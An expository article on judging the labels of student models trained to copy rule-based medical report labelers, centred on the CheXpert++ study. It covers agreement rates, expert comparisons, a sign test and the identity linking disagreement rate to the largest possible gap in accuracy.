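# Agreement with a rule-based labeler as a measure of label quality, and when a student model trained on it is preferable

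## Rule-based labelers, student models and the three comparisons between them

A rule-based labeler is a program that labels documents using hand-written rules, such as lists of words to search for and patterns that mark a statement as denied or doubtful. Researchers use these programs when a collection is too large for experts to label. Often they then train a student model to reproduce the program's labels and score it by its agreement rate, the share of items on which the student and the labeler give the same label. A high agreement rate means that the student closely copies the labeler, but the student's labels may still be wrong because the labeler makes mistakes, which the student may or may not repeat.

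Much of the evidence on this comes from chest X-rays. Hospitals keep each X-ray with a report in which a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) describes what the image shows. Training a model to find pneumonia in the images requires a label for each one, but the reports give that information only as prose. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, released 377,110 images from a Boston hospital with labels for 14 findings, which two programs had extracted from the reports of 227,827 examinations. A radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand to check the programs. Hand-labelled sets are still far smaller than automatically labelled ones. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, list the main public collections, most of which have automatic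 labels for tens or hundreds of thousands of images, alongside their own set of 650 cases that radiologists labelled from both image and report.

Expert labels are expensive, partly because someone has to write guidelines and train the annotators before labelling starts, then settle their disagreements, as Kang, van Mulligen and Kors noted in *Training text chunkers on a silver standard corpus* (2012). In medicine the annotators also have to be clinicians. In *Chexpert++*, McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020) had a clinician label about 1,100 report sentences, most of them for a single finding, in just over three hours. If each judgement took ten seconds, one person would need close to 9,000 hours to label the Boston collection at 14 judgements a report, not including any time to check the labels.

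Silver labels are labels made by a program and used in place of expert labels, which are called gold labels. They can be good enough to train on. Kang and colleagues made silver labels by having several programs vote on where the phrases in a sentence begin and end. For noun phrases, programs trained on these labels scored within a percentage point of the same programs trained on expert labels. Kang and colleagues tested both groups on expert labels, so the result is some evidence of correctness.

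### How a rule-based labeler works

The best-known labeler for chest X-ray reports is the one that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built for *CheXpert*, a collection of 224,316 images from Stanford. Take an invented sentence: "Heart is mildly enlarged with a moderate pleural effusion and possible pneumonia, but no pneumothorax." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung; a pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the same space.)

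The program first searches for mentions, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled. Each phrase is tied to one of 14 categories. Three of the phrases occur here: "pleural effusion", "pneumonia" and "pneumothorax".

Next the labeler classifies each mention. It tries one set of uncertainty rules, then the negation rules, then a second set of uncertainty rules, and the first rule that matches determines the label. A mention that matches no rule is labeled positive. The rules use the grammatical structure of the sentence, so "no" applies to the pneumothorax but not to the effusion. This improves on older programs, which counted words. An early version of NegEx, a widely used negation detector, missed that the effusion was negated in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" because its window was five words wide. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced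 the grammatical approach in *NegBio*, on which the CheXpert labeler builds.

Last, the program combines mentions, since a report may bring up the same finding several times. One positive mention makes the report positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. A finding that never comes up stays blank. For the invented sentence the labels should come out like this:

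| Finding | Words in the sentence | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | "moderate pleural effusion" | no rule matches | positive |
| Pneumonia | "possible pneumonia" | an uncertainty rule matches | uncertain |
| Pneumothorax | "no pneumothorax" | a negation rule matches | negative |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | "heart is mildly enlarged" | no phrase on the list matches | no mention |

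Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *CheXbert* that a rule-based labeler's phrase list included "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" by itself, so the labeler left cardiomegaly blank for a report that said "Heart is mildly enlarged". It also missed the misspelling "cariomegaly", and it labelled a report with "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" positive for fracture. A name missing from the list produces a blank, while a denial that no rule covers produces a false positive, because the labeler treats mentions as positive by default.

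Adding rules corrects some of a labeler's errors, but not all of them. Peng and colleagues reported that NegBio failed on double negatives such as "cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions". Irvin and colleagues handled "cannot exclude" by applying some uncertainty rules before the negation rules, so that the word "exclude" would not trigger a negative label. Smit and colleagues then found a report in which consolidation "cannot be entirely excluded", which the CheXpert labeler had marked as positive. The teams also disagreed about the correct label, since Peng and colleagues treated "cannot exclude" as a positive finding and Irvin and colleagues treated it as an uncertain one. Van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023) note in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* that rules are transparent, easy to adapt and need no labelled training data, but cannot detect a negation that nobody wrote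 a rule for.

### Why anyone trains a student on such labels

The student is usually a version of BERT, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Its trainers give it the reports with the labeler's outputs and adjust it until it reproduces those outputs. McDermott and colleagues, whose student is called CheXpert++, had three reasons for copying an existing labeler.

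Speed is the simplest of the three comparisons. Their student labelled every sentence of the Boston reports in about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, while the labeler took 2.75 hours with 32 parallel processes. Smit and colleagues measured a much larger difference on 190,460 Stanford reports. The labeler took 36 hours, while their student took 3.7 hours on a single processor core and 18 minutes with a graphics processor.

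The student also outputs probabilities, while the labeler outputs only labels. A clinician with only a few hours to review sentences can therefore focus on those where the student is least certain. However, a student trained only on the labeler's outputs estimates how likely the labeler is to assign a label, not how likely the label is to be correct.

Training can also pass gradients through a neural network, but not through yes-or-no rules. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each adjustable number in a model to reduce its error. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a model that drafts X-ray reports, and wanted to train it so that its drafts would receive the same CheXpert labels as the radiologist's reports. Because the labeler provided no gradient, they had to use reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and reward. This added a good deal of computation.

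McDermott and colleagues also explain why one could not train on the expert data behind the rules instead. The developers of the CheXpert labeler built and validated it on reports that are not public, so outsiders could get only the labeler's outputs.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a radiologist and a labeler both go through 1,000 reports for pneumothorax, and the counts are these:

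| | Radiologist: present | Radiologist: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeler: present** | 80 | 10 |
| **Labeler: absent** | 20 | 890 |

Accuracy is the share of all reports on which the label is right: (80 + 890) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of the labeler's positives that are right, 80 / 90, or 89%. Recall is the share of the true positives that the labeler found, 80 / 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

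F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.84 here. Accuracy looks so much better than the rest because most patients have no pneumothorax. A program that output "absent" for every report would be 90% accurate, with a recall of zero.

Precision and recall also show whether a system produces more false alarms or more misses. On the Dutch records, van Es and colleagues' rules had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.83 for negated terms, so they produced more false alarms. A language model trained on expert annotations had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.95.

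All of these formulas compare a system with a reference, which can be another program. If the labeler's outputs replace the radiologist's labels in the columns and the student's outputs fill the rows, the accuracy formula gives the student's agreement rate with the labeler, with no expert involved. A reported accuracy or F1 therefore means little unless the reader knows whose labels served as the reference.

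### The three comparisons

Comparing the student with the labeler measures fidelity, which is how closely the student reproduces the labeler's labels, whether or not they are right. This comparison takes little effort because the labeler can produce as many reference labels as needed.

Comparing the labeler with experts measures its correctness, meaning how often its labels match the expert standard chosen for the task. On 1,000 Stanford reports labelled by two radiologists, Irvin and colleagues' program averaged an F1 of 0.95 for detecting that a report mentions a finding, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty. The results depend on the hospital. For uncertain mentions of pneumonia, the F1 was 0.82 at Stanford, but Johnson and colleagues measured 0.47 for the same program on the Boston reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025),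 two experts looked at 120 CheXpert images, and at least one of them disputed the label on 70. In 64 of those cases, the original report supported the expert rather than the label.

Comparing the student with experts measures the student's correctness, which is what most users of a student want to know. This comparison takes experts' time.

Smit and colleagues made all three comparisons with one student, a BERT model trained only on the CheXpert labeler's outputs. Their F1 is an average over positive, negative and uncertain labels. The student scored 0.977 against the labeler on Stanford reports held back from training. On the 687 Boston reports, the labeler scored 0.743 against a radiologist and the student scored 0.755. The change of hospital may account for part of the student's drop from 0.977, but the labeler's score on the Boston reports suggests that a faithful copy of the labeler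 could not have done much better there. The student's small lead over the labeler is within the margin of error.

Three of their examples, all about cardiomegaly, show how fidelity and correctness can differ on single items. The student labelled the misspelled "cariomegaly" positive where the labeler gave a blank, a correction that lowers fidelity and raises correctness. On "Heart is mildly enlarged", the student gave the same wrong blank as the labeler, an inherited error that counts as a success in the fidelity score. The student also labelled "mild cardiomegaly" uncertain where the labeler had correctly given positive, a new error that lowers both scores. The correction and the new error both count as disagreements with the labeler, so an agreement rate does not distinguish them.

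All of this also applies when the labeler is a large language model, as it now often is. *PromptRad* (2026) describes CheX-GPT, in which GPT-4 labelled 50,000 chest X-ray reports and a BERT student trained on those labels. A student that matches GPT-4 is faithful to GPT-4, but its correctness still has to be measured. The term "silver label" is also used for labels from a language model, as in *GreenRFM* (2026), which compares such labels with a dataset's official ones. The two sets agreed on 98% of items when uncertain labels were left out and on 29% when they were counted as a separate category, so an agreement rate also depends on which items are included. Board-certified experts separately audited 565 of the model's labels.

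### Validity

A measure is valid if it captures what people use it to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines the validity of a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, as how strongly its score supports a claim based on it. The same score can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Its review of 445 language model benchmarks found that only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of validity.

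Fidelity to the labeler is clearly valid evidence that the student can replace it in an existing system without changing many labels. McDermott and colleagues used fidelity this way when they offered CheXpert++ as a drop-in replacement. Claiming that the student's labels are correct requires a further argument, and some researchers have made comparisons without one. Irvin and colleagues objected to the use of ChestX-ray14, then the most common benchmark for chest X-ray models, because an automatic labeler had produced its test labels. A model could score higher on that benchmark by matching the labeler's errors.

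It is unclear whether a student's agreement with its labeler, which is easier to measure, can stand in for its agreement with experts. CheXpert++ complicates a simple yes, because the student matched its labeler 99.81% of the time, but a clinician who examined disagreements between the two preferred the student's label in most of them.

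## The CheXpert++ study: a 99.8% match and a clinician who preferred the copy

McDermott and colleagues wanted a copy of the CheXpert labeler that ran faster and could supply probabilities and gradients. They did not expect the copy, CheXpert++, to be more accurate, but at a machine learning for healthcare conference in August 2020 they reported that a clinician usually preferred its label where the two programs disagreed. On a separate set of expert-labelled sentences, CheXpert++ scored only slightly higher than CheXpert. Both results can be true because the programs rarely disagreed and CheXpert++ repeated nearly all of CheXpert's errors.

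### Training and the two match rates

McDermott and colleagues started from clinical BERT, a version of BERT that two of them had helped train further on hospital records. They added an output layer that gives each of the 14 findings a probability for every possible label: positive, negative, uncertain or no mention. ("No Finding", the category for the absence of any disease, has only two labels.) They ran the labeler on 602,855 sentences from the Boston reports and trained the model on its outputs for five passes through the data. They used no human labels at this stage. They had set some data aside for tuning but did none, because the first model they trained matched the labeler so closely. The match rates are therefore not the best of many attempts.

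McDermott and colleagues put each report in either the training set or the test set, but radiologists reuse standard sentences, so many test sentences also appeared in training reports. Only 29,166 of the 75,748 test sentences were new to the student. The student matched the labeler on 99.93% of labels in the full test set and 99.81% in the new sentences, and McDermott and colleagues used the lower figure as their headline result.

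The CheXpert++ paper describes performance on the full test set and on its unseen sentences as nearly identical, but the disagreement rate is almost three times as high on the unseen sentences, at 0.19% against 0.07%. Each sentence gets 14 labels, so, allowing for rounding, these rates amount to between 750 and 800 disagreements on unseen sentences and between 690 and 800 on the full test set. Nearly all the disagreements must therefore be on unseen sentences. The other 46,582 sentences had occurred in training, and on those the student gave the labeler's label practically every time, even when that label was wrong. Any corrections it made were therefore almost all on unseen sentences.

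The paper's introduction mixes up these two rates. It describes the clinician as preferring the student in "the 0.07% of cases where the two systems disagree", but the clinician's examples came from the unseen sentences, where the disagreement rate is 0.19%.

### Comparison with a constant guess

Most sentences do not mention a given finding, which makes a high match rate such as 99.81% easier to reach. McDermott and colleagues compared the student with a program that ignores the sentence and always gives the labeler's most common label for each finding. Averaged over the 14 findings, this program disagrees with the labeler 9.0% of the time, so it matches about 91% of the time. The last column below shows the student's disagreement rate divided by the program's.

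| Finding | Constant guess disagrees | Student disagrees | Student's rate as a share of the guess's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 33.55% | 0.58% | 2% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | 11.70% | 0.20% | 2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 9.42% | 0.21% | 2% |
| Lung lesion | 0.96% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Airspace opacity (an abnormally white area of lung) | 8.11% | 0.19% | 2% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 6.13% | 0.13% | 2% |
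| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid) | 7.12% | 0.19% | 3% |
| Pneumonia | 3.33% | 0.23% | 7% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 5.63% | 0.26% | 5% |
| Pneumothorax | 13.43% | 0.14% | 1% |
| Pleural effusion | 16.19% | 0.25% | 2% |
| Pleural other (other problems of the lung's lining) | 0.44% | 0.03% | 7% |
| Fracture | 1.31% | 0.05% | 4% |
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers and the like) | 8.98% | 0.15% | 2% |

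The student removes about 98% of the constant guess's disagreements with the labeler, so it did learn how the labeler behaves. Comparing with the constant guess also changes which findings look easy to copy. "Pleural other" has one of the two highest match rates, 99.97%, but the constant guess would reach 99.56% without reading the sentence. After we adjust for how often each finding comes up, the student copied the labeler more closely on pneumothorax, even though the match rate there is lower, at 99.86%.

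In the text, McDermott and colleagues write that every finding matches more than 99.7% of the time, and every finding except No Finding more than 99.9%. Their table shows No Finding at 99.42% and only lung lesion, pleural other and fracture above 99.9%. The text's figures would roughly fit the full test set, where repeated sentences lower the rate of disagreement.

When the labeler gave "no mention", the student almost always did too. Mismatches were much more common among positive, negative and uncertain labels. In most of those mismatches, both programs had detected the finding but labeled it differently as affirmed, denied or uncertain. Deciding which of these the radiologist meant is harder than spotting a word, and qualified people also disagree about it.

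### The blinded comparison

McDermott and colleagues then asked a clinician, one of the paper's co-authors, to review 46 randomly chosen disagreements for each finding, or all of them for the four findings that had fewer than 46. The clinician saw each sentence and both labels, without knowing which program had produced which, and could prefer one label, reject both or answer "unsure".

The published table gives percentages. Converted to counts, they are:

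| Finding | Disagreements examined | Student preferred | Labeler preferred | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 44 | 17 | 11 | 16 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 43 | 24 | 14 | 5 |
| Cardiomegaly | 44 | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| Lung lesion | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Airspace opacity | 46 | 28 | 12 | 6 |
| Edema | 38 | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| Consolidation | 46 | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| Pneumonia | 45 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
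| Atelectasis | 46 | 32 | 11 | 3 |
| Pneumothorax | 41 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| Pleural effusion | 45 | 26 | 14 | 4 |
| Pleural other | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fracture | 14 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Support devices | 45 | 28 | 13 | 3 |
| **Total** | **514** | **308 (60%)** | **139 (27%)** | **64 (12%)** |

The remaining three are the cases in which the clinician was unsure.

The paper's text gives slightly different totals of 59% for the student, 28% for the labeler and 13% both wrong. A footnote gives 528 annotated sentences, while the table adds up to 514, so the percentages in the text could come from all 528. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

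A more important discrepancy is that McDermott and colleagues write in the abstract that the clinician preferred the student's labels "on all but one disease task", but their table shows the labeler ahead on two, lung lesion and pleural other. In the body of the paper, they treat pleural other separately because the clinician most often rejected both labels there. The clinician preferred the student's labels in more than half of the examined cases on 11 findings. On No Finding, the clinician chose the student's labels more often than the labeler's, but in only 39% of the cases.

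Among the larger samples, No Finding also has by far the most cases where both labels are wrong. A likely reason is that Irvin and colleagues designed the labeler's rule for this category for whole reports. The rule makes No Finding positive when no disease is positive or uncertain, so it should give a positive label to a single sentence like "Comparison is made with the previous film", which doesn't show whether the patient is healthy. The labeler does badly on this category even with whole reports. Johnson and colleagues found that when it marked one of the 687 hand-labelled Boston reports as No Finding, the radiologist had also marked it that way only 38% of the time.

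### A sign test on the preferences

A clinician with no real preference would be very unlikely to produce these totals by chance. A sign test leaves out the ties and treats each remaining judgement as a coin toss. Here 308 + 139 = 447 judgements favoured one program or the other. If neither program were better, the student would win 223.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √447 / 2, or 10.6. It won 308, eight standard deviations more. The probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is about 10⁻¹⁵.

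The student's share of the 447 is 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 73%.

The test assumes that the judgements are independent, and they probably are not. Radiologists reuse similar phrases, so one faulty rule in the labeler can produce a group of similar disagreements that the clinician would settle the same way. But even if the 447 judgements carried only as much information as 45 independent ones, with the same share favoring the student, the probability would still be about 0.01.

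Taken one at a time, eight of the 14 findings pass the usual threshold of 0.05, all in the student's favour. For pleural other, the clinician preferred the labeler three times and the student once, but four judgements are too few to reach that threshold, since even a 4–0 result would have a probability of 0.125 under the coin-toss assumption. On lung lesion, the labeler led 4–3, which is as close to even as seven judgements can be. Neither result is evidence that the labeler or the student is better on that finding. Fracture, at 8–3, is also within the range of chance, with a probability of 0.23.

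The totals also give too little weight to No Finding. Judging by its disagreement rate, it accounts for about 170 of the roughly 770 disagreements among the unseen sentences, but the clinician examined only 44 of them because of the cap of 46. Weighting each finding by its estimated number of disagreements changes the result to about 57% for the student, 27% for the labeler and 16% both wrong, which still leaves the student well ahead.

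This lead amounts to a very small gain in accuracy. The student was better in 57% of disagreements and worse in 27%, a net gain on 30% of them, but disagreements make up only 0.19% of labels. If the clinician was right each time, the student's accuracy on unseen sentences is about 0.06 percentage points higher than the labeler's, or six more correct labels in 10,000.

Blinding mattered here because a co-author might favor the new program. McDermott and colleagues do not report whether they shuffled the order of the two labels. Someone who knows that the labeler marks a mention as positive when no rule matches might sometimes guess which label came from it. Such guesses seem unlikely to account for a margin of more than two to one.

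A recent comparison had a similar result. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports, and radiologists reviewed cases where it disagreed with the dataset's existing labels. They sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 general cases (74%) and in 91 of 99 for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where the two sets of labels agreed least. GPT-5.4 worked from the text of the reports and was not trained on the existing labels, so its success is weak evidence on whether students correct their labelers. The labels were also either present or absent, so one side of each disagreement had to be right. CheXpert++ uses four labels, so both the labeler and its student can be wrong, and the clinician thought they were in one disagreement out of eight.

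Examining only the disagreements cannot show how often both programs give the same wrong label. Yamagishi also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports, which covers cases where the programs agree. McDermott and colleagues built a separate set of expert labels too.

### Expert labels for 540 sentences

For each combination of finding and label, such as "edema, uncertain", McDermott and colleagues randomly picked ten sentences that the labeler had labelled that way. This gave 40 sentences for each of 13 findings and 20 for No Finding, or 540 in total. Two clinicians labelled all of them, judging each sentence only on the finding it was picked for.

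The labeler was right on 71.6% of the sentences and the student on 72.0%, according to the labels of the more senior clinician. The labeler was right on 69.8% according to the other clinician.

The difference between 71.6% and 72.0% is about two sentences out of 540, which is no evidence that either program is better, though it is consistent with the small gain estimated from the blinded comparison. Both programs were wrong on more than 150 sentences, and because the student so rarely departs from the labeler, it must have inherited most of the labeler's errors. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the student "improves on CheXpert's labels simply by training to match them". That is true where the two disagree, but the improvement removed hardly any of the errors that the clinicians found.

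The labeler's 72% accuracy on the test set may understate its accuracy on the Boston collection as a whole. Sentences that do not mention the finding are easy to label, and they make up only about a quarter of the 540 test sentences but the large majority of sentences in ordinary reports. Suppose, as an illustration, that the labeler is right on 98% of the sentences it labels "no mention". It would then have to be right on about 63% of the others to average 71.6% on the test set. In ordinary text, where about 91% of labels are "no mention", it would be right about 95% of the time. McDermott and colleagues point out that the results could be reweighted this way, but they do not publish the accuracy for each label that the calculation needs.

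Sampling evenly also helps, because a random sample of 540 sentences would have included only a handful that mentioned a fracture and would have consisted mostly of easy cases.

However, because the sentences were chosen by the labeler's own output, the test mainly measures precision and is weak evidence about recall. A finding the labeler overlooked would be in one of its "no mention" sentences, and the test has only ten of those per finding. If one such sentence in 50 contained an overlooked finding, a sample of ten would probably include none.

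The two clinicians agreed with each other on 78.2% of the sentences. A program that reproduced one clinician's labels perfectly would score only 78.2% against the other's, so part of the labeler's apparent error comes from doubt about the right answer. Still, the clinicians agreed with each other about seven to eight percentage points more often than either agreed with the labeler. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* also found many faulty labels on images from the same collection. Two experts reviewed 120 images, and at least one of them disputed the label on 71. In most of those cases, the original report supported the expert.

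### Three hours of further expert labelling

McDermott and colleagues tried to improve the student with active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people should label next. For each finding, they used the student's probabilities to pick the 100 sentences it was least certain about from reports they had set aside. Removing duplicates left 1,086 sentences, which the senior clinician labelled in just over three hours. They then trained the student on these sentences for a single pass, which took less than 30 seconds.

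The student's accuracy on the 540 sentences rose from 72.0% to 79.1%. McDermott and colleagues describe the improvement over the labeler as approximately 8%, though the difference between 79.1% and the labeler's 71.6% is 7.5 percentage points, or about 40 sentences. Performance improved on most findings, sometimes by a wide margin. After five passes through more than 600,000 of the labeler's outputs, the student had labeled two more sentences correctly than the labeler, and training on about a thousand expert labels then added nearly 40 more.

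It is harder to say how much of this is a gain in correctness, because the senior clinician supplied both the extra training labels and the test labels. McDermott and colleagues did this to reduce variation between annotators, but it also means that the student could improve its score by learning how this one person labels doubtful sentences. For example, if the senior clinician labels "heart size is stable" as uncertain and a colleague would label it negative, a student that learns to label it uncertain will score higher on the senior clinician's test labels but lower on the colleague's.

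Two results suggest that this happened. The student still improved on average when measured against the other clinician's labels, but McDermott and colleagues describe that gain as "much reduced" and give no figure for it. The retrained student also agreed with the senior clinician slightly more often than the other clinician did, 79.1% against 78.2%. Since some gain remained under the other clinician's labels, some of what the student learned was probably common to both clinicians.

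Research on other tasks suggests that models can learn a good deal about the habits of individual annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested BERT on three language-understanding datasets written by paid workers. On one of them, a set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower on questions by workers absent from the training data than on a random sample of the same size. They recommend that different people write the training and test examples. The effect in CheXpert++ may well be smaller, because choosing among four labels gives a model less personal style to learn than writing whole sentences does.

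A medical study comes closer, since its experts only assigned labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) asked 11 intensive care consultants from one Glasgow hospital to rate the severity of the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale, and trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from elsewhere. The average agreement between two models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.255, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training on only 60 records must account for some of the inconsistency, and rating severity also takes more judgment than deciding whether a sentence denies a pneumothorax. Even so, each consultant would have had reason to prefer a different model.

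Clinical annotators can also disagree when they read reports. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators looked for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports and reached a kappa of only 0.085. The preferences in the blinded comparison also came from a single clinician, and a second one might have decided some of the 447 cases differently. However, the second clinician would have to switch a net total of about 85 judgements from the student to the labeler to produce a tie.

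It is also unclear how much the choice of sentences helped, because McDermott and colleagues did not train another student on 1,086 randomly chosen sentences. The gain might have come from having any expert labels. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and recommend more annotators and a procedure for settling disagreements. Smit and colleagues, working at the same time, used a larger set of expert labels and two radiologists.

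The student matched the labeler 99.81% of the time before it was retrained. McDermott and colleagues do not report the retrained student's agreement with the labeler, which has presumably fallen, since the clinician's corrections taught it to depart from the labeler more often. The original student is therefore the better choice as a drop-in replacement, though someone who wants better labels has more reason to use the retrained one.

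### Other hospitals and whole reports

McDermott and colleagues tested CheXpert++ only on reports from the Boston hospital. At another hospital, more of the sentences would be new to the student, so it would probably disagree with the labeler more often than the 0.07% seen on the full Boston test set. A clinician might or might not prefer the student's label in those disagreements, because unfamiliar wording gives the student more chances both to correct the labeler and to make new errors.

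McDermott and colleagues also tested CheXpert++ only on single sentences. Researchers usually need one label per finding for a whole report, for example to check whether an AI-written report mentions the same findings as the radiologist's. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) names CheXpert++ among the labelers developed for such comparisons. The original labeler has rules for combining mentions, but the CheXpert++ study did not examine any way to combine the student's sentence labels.

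If a user applied the labeler's rules to the student's output, corrections and new errors would not affect report labels equally, because a single positive mention makes the whole report positive. Suppose the student correctly changes a sentence from positive to negative for pleural effusion. If another sentence in the report is still positive, the report's label stays the same. A new error from negative to positive, however, is enough to make the report positive. The share of disagreements in which the clinician prefers the student's label could therefore be higher or lower for reports than the 69% found for sentences, depending on which kinds of change are most common.

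## What an agreement rate says about accuracy

CheXpert++ could gain very little accuracy over the labeler because the two programs rarely disagreed. For any student and labeler, the agreement rate limits how far apart their accuracies can be, but it doesn't measure how accurate the labeler is.

### Corrections minus new errors

Suppose an expert has labelled every item in a test set. Each item then belongs to one of five groups, and a letter stands for each group's share of the items:

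| Group | Share | Student | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right label | r | right | right |
| Inherited error (both give the same wrong label) | i | wrong | wrong |
| Correction | c | right | wrong |
| New error | e | wrong | right |
| Different labels, both wrong | d | wrong | wrong |

The student's accuracy is A_S = r + c and the labeler's is A_L = r + e. Subtracting one from the other removes r:

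A_S − A_L = c − e

Items on which the student and the labeler agree add the same amount to both accuracy scores, so the student's lead in accuracy is the share of items where it corrects the labeler's error minus the share where it introduces a new one.

Corrections and new errors are both disagreements, so the disagreement rate D limits how many there can be. Let w_S be the share of disagreements in which the student is right, and w_L the share in which the labeler is right. Then c = D × w_S and e = D × w_L, which gives

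A_S − A_L = D × (w_S − w_L)

The difference in the brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the two accuracies can differ by at most D. If a student disagrees with its labeler on 2% of items, their accuracies differ by at most two percentage points.

The FDA's 2007 guidance for makers of medical tests, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, includes an example that illustrates the identity. A new test and an older one give the same result for 211 of 220 patients and different results for nine. According to the reference standard, the best available method of finding out who has the condition, the new test is right for eight of the nine and the older test for one. The new test should therefore be right for seven more patients overall, which matches the totals of 212 for the new test and 205 for the older one. Both tests are wrong for seven of the 211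 patients on whom they agree, and comparing the tests with each other can't reveal those errors.

Those seven shared errors don't affect the size of the new test's lead, but they make the relative improvement smaller. The new test makes eight errors and the older test makes 15, so the new test roughly halves the error rate. If the tests had never been wrong together, the counts would have been one and eight, which is the same lead of seven but a much larger relative improvement. For this reason, the FDA warns that checking only the disagreements cannot establish the relative size of an improvement.

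The cancellation works for accuracy but not for F1. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example of ten items. Two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) disagree on three of them. The first labels all three positive and the second labels them negative. Only one is actually positive, so the second classifier gets one more item right. Both classifiers label three other items positive and the remaining four negative. Three of these seven items are actually positive. If they are the three that both classifiers labeled positive, the second has the higher F1, 0.86 against 0.80. If they are among the four that both labeled negative, the first has the higher F1, 0.20 against zero.

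This problem is also common with real classifiers. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared pairs of them in 28 settings, with the correct label known for every disagreement. In 21% of pairs on average, either classifier could still have had the higher F1 by 0.01 or more. Anyone comparing a student and a labeler by F1, as Smit and colleagues did, may therefore need expert labels for some items on which the two agree.

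### Two labels and more than two

With only two possible labels, one program must be right whenever the programs disagree. Then w_L = 1 − w_S, and the identity becomes

A_S − A_L = D × (2w_S − 1)

The student is more accurate than the labeler if it is right in more than half of the disagreements.

With three or more labels, both programs can be wrong when they disagree, so the student is more accurate overall if it is right in more of the disagreements than the labeler is. In the No Finding category of the CheXpert++ study, the clinician preferred the student's label in 17 of 44 disagreements and the labeler's in 11. Because 17 is less than half of 44, the two-label formula would wrongly make the student less accurate than the labeler, by 23% of the disagreement rate. The full identity makes it more accurate, by (17 − 11) / 44, or 14% of the disagreement rate.

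The labeler has only two labels for No Finding, but the clinician rejected both in 16 disagreements. Answering "neither" amounts to using a third label, so the two-label formula applies only when the expert must choose between the same two labels as the programs.

The possible gap in accuracy also shrinks when both programs are wrong on some of the items they disagree on. If both are wrong in a share b of all disagreements, their accuracies can differ by at most D × (1 − b), where D is the disagreement rate.

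### An example with 10,000 labels

Take a labeler that is right on 72% of 10,000 labels, and a student that agrees with it on 99.8%. They disagree on 20 labels. If these divide roughly as they did in the CheXpert++ study, the student is right on 12 and the labeler on five or six, with both wrong on the rest. With five for the labeler, the full count is:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Both right | 7,195 |
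| Inherited errors | 2,785 |
| Corrections | 12 |
| New errors | 5 |
| Different labels, both wrong | 3 |
| **Total** | **10,000** |

Of the 10,000 labels, the labeler gets 7,200 right and the student gets 7,207 right. When the two disagree, the student is right more than twice as often as the labeler, but it makes only 7 fewer errors overall, 2,793 compared with 2,800.

The result would have been similar however the 20 disagreements were split. Even if the student had been right in all of them, it would still have made 2,780 errors. In general, the share of labels on which a student repeats the labeler's errors is at least the labeler's error rate minus the disagreement rate, which here is 28% − 0.2% = 27.8%.

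The example's percentages come from the CheXpert++ study, but McDermott and colleagues measured the match rate on ordinary unseen sentences and the 72% on their evenly sampled set, so the example does not estimate how many errors that student made. The two programs' scores on the evenly sampled set differ by 0.4 percentage points, so they must have disagreed on at least about 0.4% of it, which is at least twice their disagreement rate on the unseen sentences. If the labeler were right on 95% of ordinary labels, it would make 500 errors in 10,000, and the student would still make 493 of them.

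The student's accuracy is much less certain at lower agreement rates. If a student agrees with the same 72%-accurate labeler on 90% of 10,000 labels, they disagree on 1,000. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 62%, if the labeler is right on all 1,000, to 82%, if the student is.

| Agreement with a labeler that is 72% accurate | Lowest possible student accuracy | Highest possible student accuracy |
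|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| 99% | 71% | 73% |
| 95% | 67% | 77% |
| 90% | 62% | 82% |
| 80% | 52% | 92% |

A very high agreement rate therefore means that the student's accuracy is close to the labeler's, whatever that is. If the labeler were 97% accurate, the student in the top row would be about 97% accurate too.

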